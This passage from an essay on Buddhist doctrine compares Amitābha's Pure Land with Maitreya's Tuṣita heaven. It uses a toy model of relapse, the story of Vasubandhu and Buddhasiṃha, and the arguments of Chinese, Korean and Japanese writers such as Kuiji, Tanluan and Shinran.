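The writer's defence depends on the beginner coming back, and the people he might have helped have to wait until he does. Dharmākara allows residents to leave but does not require it. The defence would fail for someone who used his inexperience as an excuse to stay in comfort indefinitely.

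### A toy model of speed and relapse

If practice in our world is much faster than in Sukhāvatī, but people here often fall back, then which place is better depends on how far they have to go. A simple model illustrates this. The model is the author's own, and no Buddhist text gives such probabilities.

A practitioner has to complete n steps in a row and attempts one in each life. Each attempt succeeds with a chance of 1/2, and a failure sends him back to the beginning. Let E(n) be the average number of lives he needs. He must first complete n − 1 steps, which takes E(n − 1) lives, and then live one more. Half the time he succeeds in that life. The other half he has to start again, which takes another E(n) on average. So:

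E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + ½E(n)

which simplifies to E(n) = 2E(n − 1) + 2. Since no steps take no lives, one step takes 2 lives, two take 6 and three take 14. The general formula is (2ⁿ − 1) × 2.

In a land without relapse, a practitioner who fails a step tries it again. Each step takes 2 attempts on average, so n steps take 2n attempts. Ten steps take an average of 20 lives, compared with 2,046 with relapse.

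Now suppose each attempt in the safe land takes 36,500 times as long, as in the comparison of a day with a hundred years. The last column of the table gives the resulting time in ordinary lives.

| Steps | With relapse | Without relapse, same speed | Without relapse, 36,500 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 10 | 365,000 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 20 | 730,000 |
| 19 | 1,048,574 | 38 | 1,387,000 |
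| 20 | 2,097,150 | 40 | 1,460,000 |
| 30 | 2,147,483,646 | 60 | 2,190,000 |

The risky world is quicker on average up to 19 steps. From 20 steps on, the slow, safe land is quicker, and the gap soon becomes enormous, because a constant handicap, however large, eventually matters less than a risk that grows with every step.

The result depends on the chance of success. If each attempt succeeds nine times in ten in both places, the safe land is better only for 125 steps or more. If each succeeds one time in ten, the safe land is better from seven steps. Buddhist texts suggest that the chances in this world are poor but give no number. In one early discourse, the Buddha picks up a little soil on his fingernail and says that humans who are reborn as humans are as few as those grains, compared with the soil of the whole earth.

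The result depends even more on how much progress a failure erases. If a practitioner who fails loses only his latest step, n steps take n(n + 1) lives on average, so ten steps take 110. The safe land would then be faster only for paths of 73,000 steps or more. In Buddhist terms, the truth probably lies between losing one step and losing them all. A monk who dies confused and is reborn as a god may recover what he learned once something reminds him of it. Śāriputra gave up the bodhisattva path after sixty aeons, but he did not lose all his progress, since he later became one of the Buddha's foremost disciples.

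The model also leaves out the points in the path after which nobody falls back. A stream-enterer is already safe from the worst relapses, so someone who aims to become an arahant only has to get that far without help. A bodhisattva in this world must practise for more than ten thousand aeons before reaching non-retrogression, if the scripture cited in the *Ten Doubts* is right. Safety may appeal more to people who aim at buddhahood because they are at risk of falling back for much longer.

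The model makes two other assumptions that favour the risky world. It treats the figure of 36,500, which is a ratio of merit, as a ratio of progress, though the passages about rapid awakening in buddha-fields count against this. It also assumes that a practitioner who falls here can always try again in the next life, whereas in the *Ten Doubts* he first spends countless aeons in hell.

Some Pure Land Buddhists would deny that anyone has to choose between speed and safety. In the forty-seventh vow, Dharmākara promises that bodhisattvas in other lands who hear his name will instantly reach non-retrogression. *Characteristics of Pure Land Buddhism* claims that ordinary people also become safe in this life, by reciting the name. In a verse of the *Larger Sutra* that Shinran quotes, all who hear the name and aspire to the land reach it, and their non-retrogression comes about "of itself".

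According to the web page, people who recite the name still have their greed, hatred and delusion, and they cannot fall because they are certain to go to Sukhāvatī when they die. This security does not protect their practice here, so they cannot have both advantages by staying in our world.

The plan in the *Ten Doubts* does well in the model because a bodhisattva would stay in the slow land only until he could no longer relapse, and would then work here at full speed. Its disadvantage is that training there takes 36,500 times as long. A resident with an unlimited life has time for this, but the people he means to rescue would be suffering in our world in the meantime.

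## Choosing between a heaven with a teacher and the Pure Land

Many Buddhists hoped to train under a great teacher without leaving our world by joining Maitreya, the next buddha, in Tuṣita. Tuṣita is the fourth of the six sense-pleasure heavens, and Maitreya teaches the gods there until it is time for him to descend to earth. It has goddesses and palaces like the neighbouring heavens, so the dispute over whether to go there or to Sukhāvatī was partly about whether a resident teacher is enough to make such a heaven a good place to practise.

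The main scripture about Tuṣita is the *Maitreya Ascent Sutra*. In the English version on Shingan's Portal, the monk Upāli asks where Maitreya will be reborn. He is puzzled because the Buddha has predicted that Maitreya will become a buddha, yet Maitreya does not practise meditation and still has his afflictions. The Buddha answers that in twelve years Maitreya will die and be reborn in Tuṣita. Hayashi Kana, in a Japanese article on the rivalry between devotees of Amitābha and of Maitreya, cites a passage in which Maitreya teaches there in six periods every day and night, and in a single period makes a vast number of gods safe from falling back. The sutra therefore promises non-retrogression, as the Pure Land scriptures do.

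### The three masters

The best-known warning about Tuṣita comes from Xuanzang (602–664), who translated the *Smaller Sutra* but hoped to go to Tuṣita himself. His record of his travels in India, translated by Li as *The Great Tang Dynasty Record of the Western Regions*, includes a story about Ayodhyā. Vasubandhu, his elder brother Asaṅga and Asaṅga's disciple Buddhasiṃha all practised in order to see Maitreya. Asaṅga was already going up to Tuṣita at night to receive treatises from Maitreya, which he taught by day. The three agreed that whoever died first and got his wish would come back and tell the others.

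Buddhasiṃha, who kept the monastic rules faultlessly, died first, and three years passed without news. Then Vasubandhu died, and after another six months without news, followers of other religions sneered that both men must have had a bad rebirth. One night, while Asaṅga was teaching meditation, the lamp dimmed, the sky grew bright and Vasubandhu came down into the courtyard as a god. He had been born from a lotus in the inner part of Tuṣita, where Maitreya welcomed him by a new name, and he had walked round Maitreya once and come straight back. When Asaṅga asked about Buddhasiṃha, Vasubandhu said he had seen him in the outer part, so busy with sensual pleasures that he scarcely had time to look at Vasubandhu. "Let it be so," said Asaṅga, and asked what Maitreya looked like and what he taught.

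Vasubandhu answered that Maitreya taught exactly what Asaṅga did. People may have first told the story because this answer gives Asaṅga's treatises the approval of a future buddha.

The *Ten Doubts*, which defends Sukhāvatī, uses the same story against Tuṣita. In its seventh doubt, as Pruden translates it, Vasubandhu stays for one sermon but takes three years to return, and explains that the days there are long. The writer leaves out the exchange about Maitreya's teaching and makes Buddhasiṃha's failure worse. In Xuanzang's version Buddhasiṃha has no time to look at Vasubandhu, but here he has never seen Maitreya. The writer concludes that if even minor bodhisattvas cling to pleasure in Tuṣita, ordinary people will do so all the more. Pruden calls the lost disciple Siṃhabhadra, but Purelanders' *Three Bodhisattvas Who Cultivated To Reach Tuṣita* (2021), a Chinese retelling based on the *Ten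 Doubts*, gives him the same Chinese name as Xuanzang.

Later writers usually speak of an inner and an outer court. The Chinese text of Xuanzang's story, which Purelanders (2019) print beside the English, has an inner and an outer "assembly", so Beal, in *Buddhist records of the Western world*, puts Buddhasiṃha in "the outside crowd". A court suggests a separate, walled place, but people may be on the edge of a crowd simply because they are not paying attention. Vasubandhu could see Buddhasiṃha while walking round Maitreya, so Buddhasiṃha could presumably have seen Maitreya by turning his head.

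The delays are also much shorter in heavenly time. One day in Tuṣita equals 400 human years, so Vasubandhu's six months are just under two minutes, about long enough to walk around someone once. The three years in the *Ten Doubts* are nearly eleven minutes, enough for a short sermon. Buddhasiṃha's three and a half years of silence in Xuanzang's version are less than thirteen minutes, so he could have given Vasubandhu's excuse too. By this calculation, which the tellers probably never made, Buddhasiṃha lapsed very quickly.

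Buddhasiṃha falls from heaven in Jenkins's account, but neither version includes this fall. According to the *Maitreya Ascent Sutra*, nobody who takes refuge in Maitreya can backslide on the path to awakening. If that promise covered him, he was in much the same position as Sakka, who was safe as a stream-enterer but in no hurry to go further.

### The case against Tuṣita

Chinese writers did not at first treat the two destinations as rivals. Jizang (549–623) compared a scripture about Maitreya with the *Contemplation Sutra*, but only to ask which audience each was for. According to Hayashi, the ranking began with Daochuo (562–645), who gave four reasons for preferring Sukhāvatī. Jiacai, who found Daochuo's book muddled, expanded the comparison to ten differences in purity and seven in ease of entry. Huaigan, a pupil of Shandao, ranked the two under twelve headings:

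- the lord of the land
- the place
- the company
- lifespan
- inner and outer
- bodily colour
- bodily marks
- supernormal powers
- unwholesome states
- removal of offences
- enjoyment
- manner of birth

The *Ten Doubts*, an anonymous eighth-century text, drew on this discussion. The table lists the main criteria and names Huaigan beside any that match one of his headings.

| Criterion | What critics say about Tuṣita | What they say about Sukhāvatī | Who uses it |
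|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespan | 4,000 heavenly years, with some early deaths, and then rebirth | Beyond measure, with no early deaths | Daochuo, Jiacai, Huaigan |
| Sense pleasures | Goddesses arouse desire, and the gods are too charmed to exert themselves | There are no women and no active desire | Jiacai, *Ten Doubts*; Huaigan under "enjoyment" |
| Company | Many residents love pleasure and lack faith | Everyone is safe from falling back | Daochuo, *Ten Doubts*, Huaigan |
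| Birds, trees and wind | They only entertain the gods (Daochuo), or make no such sounds at all (*Ten Doubts*) | They teach, and hearers awaken | Daochuo, *Ten Doubts* |
| Music | Better than any on earth | Better still, by an enormous factor | Daochuo |
| Risk of falling back | Real, because Tuṣita is within the three spheres | None | Daochuo, Jiacai, *Ten Doubts* |
| Ease of entry | Ten good precepts, or deep meditation, by one's own effort | Five precepts or ten thoughts, with the help of Amitābha's vows | Jiacai, *Ten Doubts* |

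Huaigan is missing from the row on falling back because he disagreed with the others. Besides his twelve headings, he listed fifteen ways the practices for the two places are alike and eight ways they differ. The fifteenth similarity is that both lead to non-retrogression, as the scriptures about each place promise, though he still recommended Sukhāvatī.

In Japan, Genshin (942–1017) took up the ranking and the question of ease in his *Ōjōyōshū*, a widely read handbook on birth in the Pure Land. Kakehashi, in a published comment on Hayashi's article, says that this made the comparison a major topic in the Tendai school, and later Tendai collections quote many of the older Chinese and Korean arguments. In 1146, the monk Chinkai gave seven new reasons why Sukhāvatī is easier to enter.

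Some of the criteria are weaker than others. Daochuo praises the music without relating it to practice, and a heaven with better music might be more distracting. The objection to goddesses assumes a male practitioner and treats women as the cause of his desire. It also leaves out goddesses who practise, such as Sirimā, who became a non-returner in the heaven just below Tuṣita.

The objection about lifespan is weaker than it looks, because people who chose Tuṣita did not plan to stay for ever. They expected the most promising part to begin when their life there ended, when they would come down to earth with Maitreya, hear the three great sermons he will give as a buddha, and become arahants. In a note, Pruden cites the *Treatise on the Great Perfection of Wisdom* for the figures of 1,250 disciples in Śākyamuni's community and 9.9 billion to be saved at Maitreya's first sermon alone.

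The dates conflict, however. A full life in Tuṣita lasts 576 million human years, and Maitreya is not due on earth for about five and a half billion, so a god born in Tuṣita today would die long before Maitreya came down. Yet Maitreya himself is supposed to spend only one life there, so the two numbers must come from different reckonings. His followers evidently assumed that they would live there until he left.

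The *Ten Doubts* has a better reply to the plan. It points out that countless people saw Śākyamuni without becoming arahants, and predicts that many who meet Maitreya will do no better. Meeting a buddha on earth does not guarantee arahantship, just as living in Maitreya's heaven did not help Buddhasiṃha.

### Xuanzang's choice

Xuanzang told the story of Buddhasiṃha and still hoped for Tuṣita. Beal mentions that on his deathbed Xuanzang longed fervently to share the happiness of those born there. Xuanzang did not write down his reasons, but the Chinese compiler Daoshi reported them, and Kakehashi summarises his account. Xuanzang said that monks and lay people all over India practised to join Maitreya. He considered the practice easy because Tuṣita, like the human world, is in the sense-pleasure sphere, and he said that teachers of both the Mahāyāna and the older schools approved of it. In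 his view, only bodhisattvas at an advanced stage can perceive Sukhāvatī, and scriptures that promise ordinary people immediate birth there mean birth at some later time, with the promise serving as encouragement.

The *Ten Doubts* answers this last argument in its eighth doubt. The writer accepts that birth may come later for people who only wish for it, but denies that this applies to ten concentrated thoughts at the moment of death, because those are a practice.

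Xuanzang's pupil Kuiji (632–682) wrote the fullest defence of Tuṣita in a commentary on the *Maitreya Ascent Sutra*. Hayashi describes the commentary in detail. Kuiji says that Tuṣita is in our world, and that Buddhists of every school and even non-Buddhists believe in it. He also replies to the argument about goddesses. He says that some may be apparitions made by buddhas or bodhisattvas, and that if they are real, newcomers will also hear Maitreya explain what is wrong with desire.

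Kuiji asks why being in the sense-pleasure sphere should make everyone fall back. He argues that a person who has reached non-retrogression keeps it anywhere, and that a person who has not reached it has no reason to be safe in Sukhāvatī either. This challenges the idea that a place can keep people from relapsing, but does not quite refute it, because someone who would relapse elsewhere could still be safe in a place where nothing causes relapse. The *Ten Doubts* later gave reasons to think Sukhāvatī is such a place. But Kuiji does answer Daochuo, who had inferred the danger simply from Tuṣita's position within the three spheres.

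Kuiji was also a philosopher of the Yogācāra, or "mind-only", school, which holds that consciousness produces what people perceive. In the sutra, the gods build Maitreya's palaces with their own merit. Kuiji thinks a future buddha would not need builders and traces each feature to Maitreya's past practice. The walls round the palaces, for instance, come from keeping precepts, because precepts guard the senses. Sukhāvatī's defenders likewise argued that Dharmākara's practice had made it. On Kuiji's account, one person's practice also made Tuṣita, so that argument no longer favours Sukhāvatī.

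Nearness also mattered to ordinary monks. In a collection of biographies from 519, Hayashi finds several who visited Maitreya in meditation while still alive. An arahant from Central Asia went up to ask Maitreya about the ordination of a Chinese monk named Zhiyan. Another monk, Tanjie, chose Tuṣita because he wanted to be where his teacher Daoan was going, as he told a pupil who asked why he did not want to go to the Pure Land in the west.

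### How fair was the comparison?

Most surviving comparisons are by people who had already chosen Sukhāvatī. Hayashi knows of only one surviving work, Kuiji's commentary, that argues for Tuṣita over Sukhāvatī. She also thinks Tuṣita was harder to defend on doctrinal grounds, and that even Kuiji could not list many advantages.

The critics did not always treat the scriptures about Maitreya fairly. Hayashi points out that Daochuo declared Tuṣita unsafe although the *Maitreya Ascent Sutra* repeatedly says otherwise. In effect, Daochuo put Vasubandhu's *Discourse on the Pure Land*, which places Sukhāvatī beyond the three spheres, above the words of the Buddha. The birds and trees he describes seem to come from a different scripture, about the earth when Maitreya comes down. Kaneko, whom Hayashi cites, thinks mixing scriptures in this way was normal at the time, so it may have been an honest mistake.

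The *Ten Doubts* is harder to excuse in its treatment of the requirements for entry. To show that Tuṣita is difficult to reach, it quotes a line from the *Maitreya Ascent Sutra* about entering deeply into meditation, which is the hardest of six practices the sutra lists. The others are earning merit, behaving properly, sweeping stupas, offering incense and flowers, and reciting scriptures. Kuiji, commenting on the same sentence, went to the other extreme and said that any one of the six was enough for the highest of his three grades. For the lowest grade, he required only calling Maitreya's name once, which is even easier than the ten thoughts that Jiacai required.

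The critics also judged Tuṣita by Buddhasiṃha, its least attentive resident, but judged Sukhāvatī by its promises. A fairer comparison would set him beside the doubters in Sukhāvatī, who spend 500 years in palaces without seeing Amitābha, or the worst offenders, who spend twelve great kalpas in a closed lotus and would miss Maitreya's coming. Matsuo (2024), in *A Debate about the Pure Land and Tuṣita*, reports that Chinkai had to answer the objection that people in Sukhāvatī may wait a long time inside a lotus before meeting the Buddha.

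The comparison still favours Sukhāvatī in one respect. The doubters there long to leave their palaces, while Buddhasiṃha is enjoying himself in Tuṣita and nothing in the story suggests that he wants to leave. Maitreya is close by but does not interrupt him. In Amitābha's land, people hear the teaching from the birds, trees and water whether they look for it or not. If Tuṣita's birds only entertain, as Daochuo believed, a god there hears the teaching only when he goes to listen.

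This argument does not depend on trusting the critics. Xuanzang's story is better evidence than any of their lists that people who hoped for Tuṣita knew about the danger, because he had every reason to leave Buddhasiṃha out. In the same story, Vasubandhu went straight to Maitreya, so a teacher in heaven helped one of the two men who died. The *Ten Doubts* mentions this but draws no conclusion from it.

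Vasubandhu's success is also awkward for the *Ten Doubts* because it cites the *Discourse on the Pure Land* as a reason to seek birth in Sukhāvatī, then reports that the supposed author of the *Discourse* went to Tuṣita. Shin Buddhists later honoured Vasubandhu as one of seven Pure Land patriarchs, while Xuanzang's successors revered him for his verses on consciousness. Keyworth notes that an early biography of Vasubandhu, which Paramārtha translated into Chinese, does not mention the *Discourse*. Although both groups could cite a work attributed to him, neither had good evidence of where he hoped to be reborn.

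The story is also part of the evidence that Zhiyi did not write the *Ten Doubts*, since he died before Xuanzang was born. Soboku defended the traditional attribution and called the passage a later insertion. The website Pure Land Buddhism still presents the seventh doubt as Zhiyi's answer to people who prefer Tuṣita, which gives it the authority of another school's founder.

Some people took these criteria seriously but joined neither party. One of the biographies Hayashi surveyed is of a monk named Linggan, who meditated on Maitreya's palace and came within sight of Tuṣita when he nearly died. He then decided against Tuṣita because gods are still subject to rebirth, but instead of Sukhāvatī he chose a third pure land, the Lotus Treasury world.

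Korean writers were more even-handed. Kyŏnghŭng, a monk of the kingdom of Silla, rejected both the claim that Maitreya's heaven was easier to enter and the claim that the Pure Land was. He said that Maitreya and Amitābha had each made vows, that each comes to meet the dying, and that people can reach either place by calling a name. A treatise attributed to another Silla monk, Wŏnhyo, says that the difficulty depends on a person's karmic connections, since all buddhas and bodhisattvas are equally compassionate.

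Before the quarrel began, some people asked for both. In an inscription from the Northern Wei dynasty (386–534), the nun Faqing dedicates a statue of Maitreya for the benefit of her parents and ancestors. She asks for rebirth in the blissful land of the west and for a place under Maitreya's tree when he gives his three sermons. The two wishes are compatible, because Dharmākara's vows allow residents of Sukhāvatī to leave, and the *Ten Doubts* itself advises people to train there and then come back. Hiraoka, a historian whom Hayashi quotes, however, takes such inscriptions as a sign that people did not understand the difference between the two goals.

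## A place to practise or the goal itself

How much Sukhāvatī differs from a heaven such as Tuṣita, and in what way, depends partly on what people expect to do in Sukhāvatī. Most people who compared the two expected to study under Amitābha and become buddhas later. Other Buddhists have held that arriving is itself awakening, that a land is pure whenever the mind is pure, or that the reason for going is to come back and help others.

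### Studying first

On a plain reading of the sutras, people go to Sukhāvatī to learn. Newcomers in the *Contemplation Sutra* hear lessons suited to them and reach particular stages after days or aeons. Shinran quotes verses by Shandao that give the same order, in which people reach their lotus, hear the teaching, and then the vows and practices of the ten bodhisattva stages appear in them naturally. Tibetan Buddhists who pray to go there also generally expect to learn from Amitābha.

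Shinran also quotes Yuanzhao (1048–1116), a Chinese expert on monastic discipline. Yuanzhao says that people who try to break through delusion in this world use self-power, their own effort, while those who go to another world to hear the teaching and awaken there must rely on other-power. He sees both as ways to bring people to realise their own minds, so for him Sukhāvatī is a different route to the same awakening.

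Tanluan gives other-power a larger role. The *Discourse on the Pure Land* promises that a bodhisattva will awaken "swiftly", and he explains this with three of Dharmākara's vows. People who call the name ten times are born in the land under the eighteenth vow and stop wandering through the three spheres. They are then certain of nirvana under the eleventh. Bodhisattvas there surpass ordinary bodhisattvas and carry out the practices of all the stages under the twenty-second. People in Sukhāvatī still practise, but Tanluan thinks that Amitābha's vow completes their practice, just as it brought them there. He argues that otherwise Dharmākara would have made the vows in vain, though this assumes that the vows were effective.

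Tanluan illustrates self-power and other-power with two ways of travelling. His example of self-power is people who keep the precepts because they fear the miserable realms. Keeping the precepts enables them to meditate, and meditation gives them supernormal powers with which they can roam the four continents. His example of other-power is a weak man who cannot get off the ground on a donkey, but who can ride through the air to all the same places if he joins the procession of a wheel-turning king.

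The man on the donkey presumably stays in the air only as long as he stays with the king. If Sukhāvatī is a training ground, its residents depend on Amitābha in the same way, so it matters a great deal that his life is limitless. Shandao therefore had to explain a scripture in which Amitābha, like Akṣobhya, eventually enters nirvana. In Shinran's *Chapter on True Buddha and Land*, Shandao answers that only buddhas understand what it means for a buddha to enter nirvana or not. He then cites a dialogue in which Śākyamuni teaches that even nirvana is an illusion, and that he tells beginners otherwise only to avoid frightening them. Shandao concludes that there is no contradiction. His answer may be philosophically satisfying, but it would not reassure a student who wants to know whether Amitābha will still be there to teach him.

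On this first view, the Pure Land differs from a heaven because it offers better conditions. Much of this difference is a matter of degree. Tuṣita also has a teacher, and some heavens have birds that preach. The main exception is the promise that nobody will fall back, though Maitreya's followers claimed the same for Tuṣita.

### Awakening on arrival

Shinran thought that people who reach the true Pure Land have nothing left to learn, so they do not wait in a lotus or listen to lessons about suffering. In *Wholehearted*, he writes that a person who has entered it completely "immediately realizes the supreme nirvana".

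Shinran argues that greed and anger constantly spoil whatever good people do, so even someone who practises as urgently as if his hair were on fire produces only "poisoned" good. But the practice by which Dharmākara created the land was pure at every moment. Shinran concludes that poisoned good cannot get people into such a land. They need Dharmākara's own pure mind, and Amitābha gives it to them as shinjin, the entrusting that the eighteenth vow requires. Shinran thinks even their wish to be born there begins with Amitābha, as his command summoning them.

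For Shinran, other-power is solely the power of Amitābha's vow, and a practitioner cannot add to it. Inagaki, in *Reflections on the Kyo Gyo Shin Sho*, contrasts this with the ordinary bodhisattva path, where people complete the practices and then awaken. Amitābha has already completed the practices and gives them to people through his name, so people "do not need to cultivate any practice whatsoever".

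The wording of the eleventh vow does not obviously support this. Dharmākara promises that the humans and gods "in my land" will be among those who are certain of awakening, and that they will reach nirvana. In *Passages on the Two Aspects of the Tathagata's Directing of Virtue*, Shinran moves the first promise to this world, so that people become certain as soon as they entrust themselves to Amitābha and reach nirvana when they are born in the land. Tanluan gives this reading some support. In a passage that appears in Shinran's *A Collection of Passages on the Types of Birth*, Tanluan quotes a sutra as saying that both those already born there and those who earnestly desire to be born there become certain.

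Shinran also says that people with this entrusting are equal to Maitreya, because they too will become buddhas after their present life. Someone who hopes to sit at Maitreya's feet in Tuṣita is therefore aiming too low. Shinran also compares people with this entrusting to stream-enterers, who may be sleepy and lazy but will never be reborn a twenty-ninth time. Sakka was like this, and went back to his parks and music after he had become safe. Shinran considers people who rely on other-power even safer. In The Matheson Trust's *Tannisho*, a translated record of his sayings, they need no other form of good and have no evil to fear.

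Shinran assigns the long waits and the lessons in the sutras to provisional lands within Amitābha's realm, which people reach by relying on their own meditation and good deeds. He distinguishes these from the true land, which people reach through the eighteenth vow. The provisional lands differ in thousands of ways because the practices that lead to them do. The nine grades and the Realm of Indolence and Pride belong to these lands. In the true land, grades have no meaning, and a person awakens "in the space of an instant". Tanluan had already compared the disappearance of the nine grades to two rivers that taste the same once they reach the sea.

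The training ground therefore still exists for Shinran, but as a second-best destination. He chooses descriptions of the true land that mention limitless light, all-knowing wisdom and a vastness like space, and that omit the ponds, robes and meals. He also quotes Shandao, who calls the land of bliss the realm of nirvana itself.

Shinran quotes the *Nirvana Sutra*, a Mahāyāna scripture, to explain how nirvana can be blissful. In it the Buddha distinguishes the passing pleasures of ordinary people from the lasting pleasure of buddhas. He gives four reasons for calling nirvana "great pleasure": it ends ordinary pleasures along with pain, it is perfectly quiet, it is all-knowing, and a buddha's body does not decay. The last two reasons distinguish nirvana more clearly than the first two from the highest heavens of the form sphere, whose gods also feel only calm but are not all-knowing and eventually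 die.

If Shinran is right, the Pure Land is a different kind of reality from a heaven, and several earlier difficulties disappear. Newcomers would not become attached to the food, because someone who has reached nirvana is no longer greedy. They would not need pain to make them start practising either. But Shinran's reading depends on treating much of Śākyamuni's description as provisional. In a literal reading of the *Contemplation Sutra*, most newcomers are still students.

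### A pure mind and a pure land

In the first chapter of the *Vimalakīrtinirdeśa*, the Buddha says that a bodhisattva who wants a pure land should purify his mind, because when the mind is pure, the buddha-land is pure. Śāriputra wonders whether Śākyamuni's own mind was impure when he was a bodhisattva, since this world is full of hills, pits and thorns. The Buddha asks him whether the sun and moon are dark because blind people cannot see them. A Brahmā god then says that this world looks to him like a heavenly palace. The Buddha touches the ground with his toe, and everything appears to be made of jewels. He says that his land is always like this, and compares the way people see it to the gods' food, which looks different to each god according to his merit even when they all eat from one bowl.

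Chan (in Japan, Zen) Buddhists used this teaching against people who hoped to be reborn in Amitābha's western land. Their main text for this was the *Platform Sutra*, which presents the sermons of Huineng (638–713), the school's Sixth Patriarch. A prefect asks him whether people who recite Amitābha's name will be born there. In the translation in 500 Yojanas' *Seeking the Pure Land in the Wrong Place*, Huineng replies that the Buddha taught about the land as an inducement to practise, and that its apparent distance of 108,000 miles stands for the ten evils and eight wrongs "right within ourselves". He adds that the Buddha called it distant for people of limited capacity and near for those with more.

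Huineng handles the scriptures loosely. He says that the Buddha taught in Śrāvastī that the Pure Land is "not far from here." The *Smaller Sutra* is set in Śrāvastī, but in it the land lies beyond a hundred thousand koṭis of other buddha-lands. The remark resembles what the Buddha tells Queen Vaidehī in the *Contemplation Sutra*, which is set in another city.

He then says that a person of the East who has done wrong recites the Buddha's name in order to be born in the West, and asks where a person of the West who does wrong hopes to be born by reciting it. This is a dilemma for anyone who hopes to solve a moral problem by moving. If people in the West can still do wrong, they need yet another land to escape to. If they cannot, it is presumably because their minds are pure, and people could purify their minds without going anywhere.

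Hsuan Hua, a twentieth-century Chan teacher who also encouraged Pure Land practice, replies in his commentary in *The Sixth Patriarch's Dharma Jewel Platform Sutra* that Huineng was only trying to break his listeners' attachment to the idea of going to the West. He says the people of the West never do wrong and do not have to purify their minds, which are "pure to begin with".

This answers half of the dilemma but concedes the other half. It also does not fit the worst offenders in the *Contemplation Sutra*, who still have evil karma to extinguish when their lotuses open. A better reply is that a place can help to purify a mind. The *Ten Doubts* roughly argues this by pointing to the good company and constant reminders in Sukhāvatī. People who could easily purify their minds here would not need to go, but most people have been trying for a long time. Simply telling them to have pure minds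 is a little like the birds in the Yāma heaven telling the gods to be careful, since the advice is correct but the listeners are in no condition to follow it.

Shinran was less patient with this view. In the preface to his chapter on entrusting, he complains about people who are lost in ideas of "self-nature" and "mind-only" and disparage awakening in the Pure Land.

Pure Land writers still accepted that the Buddha and the mind are closely connected. In the *Contemplation Sutra*, Śākyamuni says that the mind which visualises the Buddha becomes the Buddha and is the Buddha. In a passage Shinran quotes, Tanluan explains this by comparing the Buddha to fire and the mind to wood. Fire comes from wood and cannot exist apart from it, so it burns the wood up and turns it into fire. Because wood does not burn until something sets it alight, Tanluan can use the comparison to say that there is no Buddha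 outside the mind without saying that an ordinary mind is already awake.

The *Vimalakīrtinirdeśa* also supports Huineng less than the famous line suggests. The Buddha is explaining how a bodhisattva prepares a land for others, much as Dharmākara does, and he adds that when a sincere bodhisattva becomes a buddha, people without deceit will be born in his land. Vimalakīrti also advises his visitors on how to reach a pure land after death, which assumes that such a place exists.

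If a land's purity depends only on the person looking at it, the Pure Land and the heavens no longer differ as places. A heedless person would treat Sukhāvatī as a heaven, while someone with a pure mind could find a pure land even among the nymphs of the Thirty-three. This makes non-retrogression harder to explain, because a mind that has become pure could become impure again, and the person would have no safe surroundings to rely on. A defender of Huineng would probably reply that a truly awakened mind does not relapse, but that promise depends on awakening rather than on the land, and early Buddhists had already made it about stream-enterers in any world.

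### Going in order to return

In the twenty-second vow, bodhisattvas who leave to help other worlds are only an exception to the main promise. Tanluan and Shinran made the exception much more important.

Tanluan divides the last of the five practices in the *Discourse on the Pure Land*, directing one's merit to others, into two parts. In "going", people give their merit to all beings and aspire to be born in Sukhāvatī together with them. In "returning", people who have been born there and have mastered meditation and insight come back to "the thick forests of birth-and-death" to lead others to awakening. The *Discourse* describes such bodhisattvas as taking on various bodies and playing freely among beings in pain. Their play consists of teaching, unlike the excessive play that made some gods fall from heaven. Tanluan compares the bodhisattvas' play to an asura's harp, which makes music without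 anyone touching the strings.

Tanluan also insists that bodhisattvas must complete their own training before they can help others, and that they cannot complete it unless they are able to help others. Unlike the defence of beginners in the *Ten Doubts*, the second requirement excludes anyone who means to train for ever.

Shinran goes further and makes both going and returning the work of Amitābha, so that a practice Tanluan expected of bodhisattvas becomes something they receive. One sentence of Tanluan's commentary shows the change. In the literal translation in Purelanders' *What Is Unsurpassable Bodhicitta?* (2020), "directing" means giving all beings the merit that one has collected oneself. In the English version of Shinran, Amitābha gives the merit he has gathered.

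Shinran calls the twenty-second vow the vow of our return, and says that neither benefiting oneself nor others comes from the practitioner's own aspiration. His reading is hard to reconcile with the vow itself, which exempts bodhisattvas who leave "in accordance with their own original vows", but it answers the worry that residents might enjoy themselves and never come back. Gatenby, in *The Way of Jodo Shinshu*, quotes Shinran as calling the return a "benefit we receive", which is the ability to guide others. On this account, someone who has received everything Amitābha gives will not want to remain in comfort while others suffer.

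Hase (2011) writes in *The Problem of Merit Transference and the Kyōgyōshinshō* that scholars have interpreted Shinran's idea of returning in various ways, but that it is not clear whether any of them captures what he meant. One question is who returns. "Our return" seems to mean that each believer returns after death, but a believer could also see the teachers who led him to Amitābha as people who had already come back.

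If people go to Sukhāvatī in order to return, it differs from a heaven in purpose. The gods are reborn among humans because their lives have run out, and most of them would rather stay. Maitreya is an exception, but his followers hope to become arahants when they come down with him, so most of them make the journey for their own benefit. This difference does not depend on how comfortable either place is, because a bodhisattva who goes to Sukhāvatī to learn how to rescue people would have the same purpose even if it were uncomfortable.

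### Wanting a nicer heaven

Tanluan did not think that people who simply want a heaven that lasts would be born in the Pure Land, though a critic could say that this is what ordinary devotees want. In Shinran's quotation of him, a person who merely hears of the uninterrupted bliss there and wants to be born "for the sake of the bliss", without awakening the mind that aspires to supreme enlightenment, "will not be able to attain birth". Purelanders' literal translation agrees on every important point.

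Tanluan's warning is about someone who has no aspiration to awaken and knows nothing about the land except that it is pleasant, so it does not cover a person who wants to become a buddha and also looks forward to the music. Taira (2010), in *T'an-luan's Concept of "Attainment of Birth" in his Pure Land Teaching*, describes the wish to be born there as the demand of suffering people for an answer to the basic problem of their existence. Wanting to be free of suffering is different from wanting better entertainment, which Tanluan explicitly rejects.

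Tanluan defines the required aspiration as the wish to become a buddha, which he equates with the wish to save all beings and, in turn, with the wish to bring them to birth in a buddha's land. Anyone who has this aspiration therefore wants other people to go too. This makes the Pure Land a poor object for selfish desire, although unselfish people also benefit from it themselves. Tanluan imagines a bodhisattva who vows not to become a buddha until everyone else has, and compares him to someone who tries to burn a whole field of grass and wood with a pair of wooden tongs. The tongs burn up long before the field does. In the same way, the bodhisattva becomes a buddha before everyone else because he put their liberation ahead of his own.

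According to Tanluan's warning, a doubter who cared only about the furnishings of his palace would never reach it either.

Tanluan's rule that only people who aspire to awakening can be born in the Pure Land conflicts with the story of the murderer in the *Contemplation Sutra*, who calls Amitābha's name when dying but begins to aspire to awakening only after his lotus opens. The rule would exclude him, yet Tanluan accepts elsewhere that ten thoughts are enough. Tanluan bases the rule on the *Larger Sutra*, where people in all three grades aspire to awakening, but the murderer is not one of those people.

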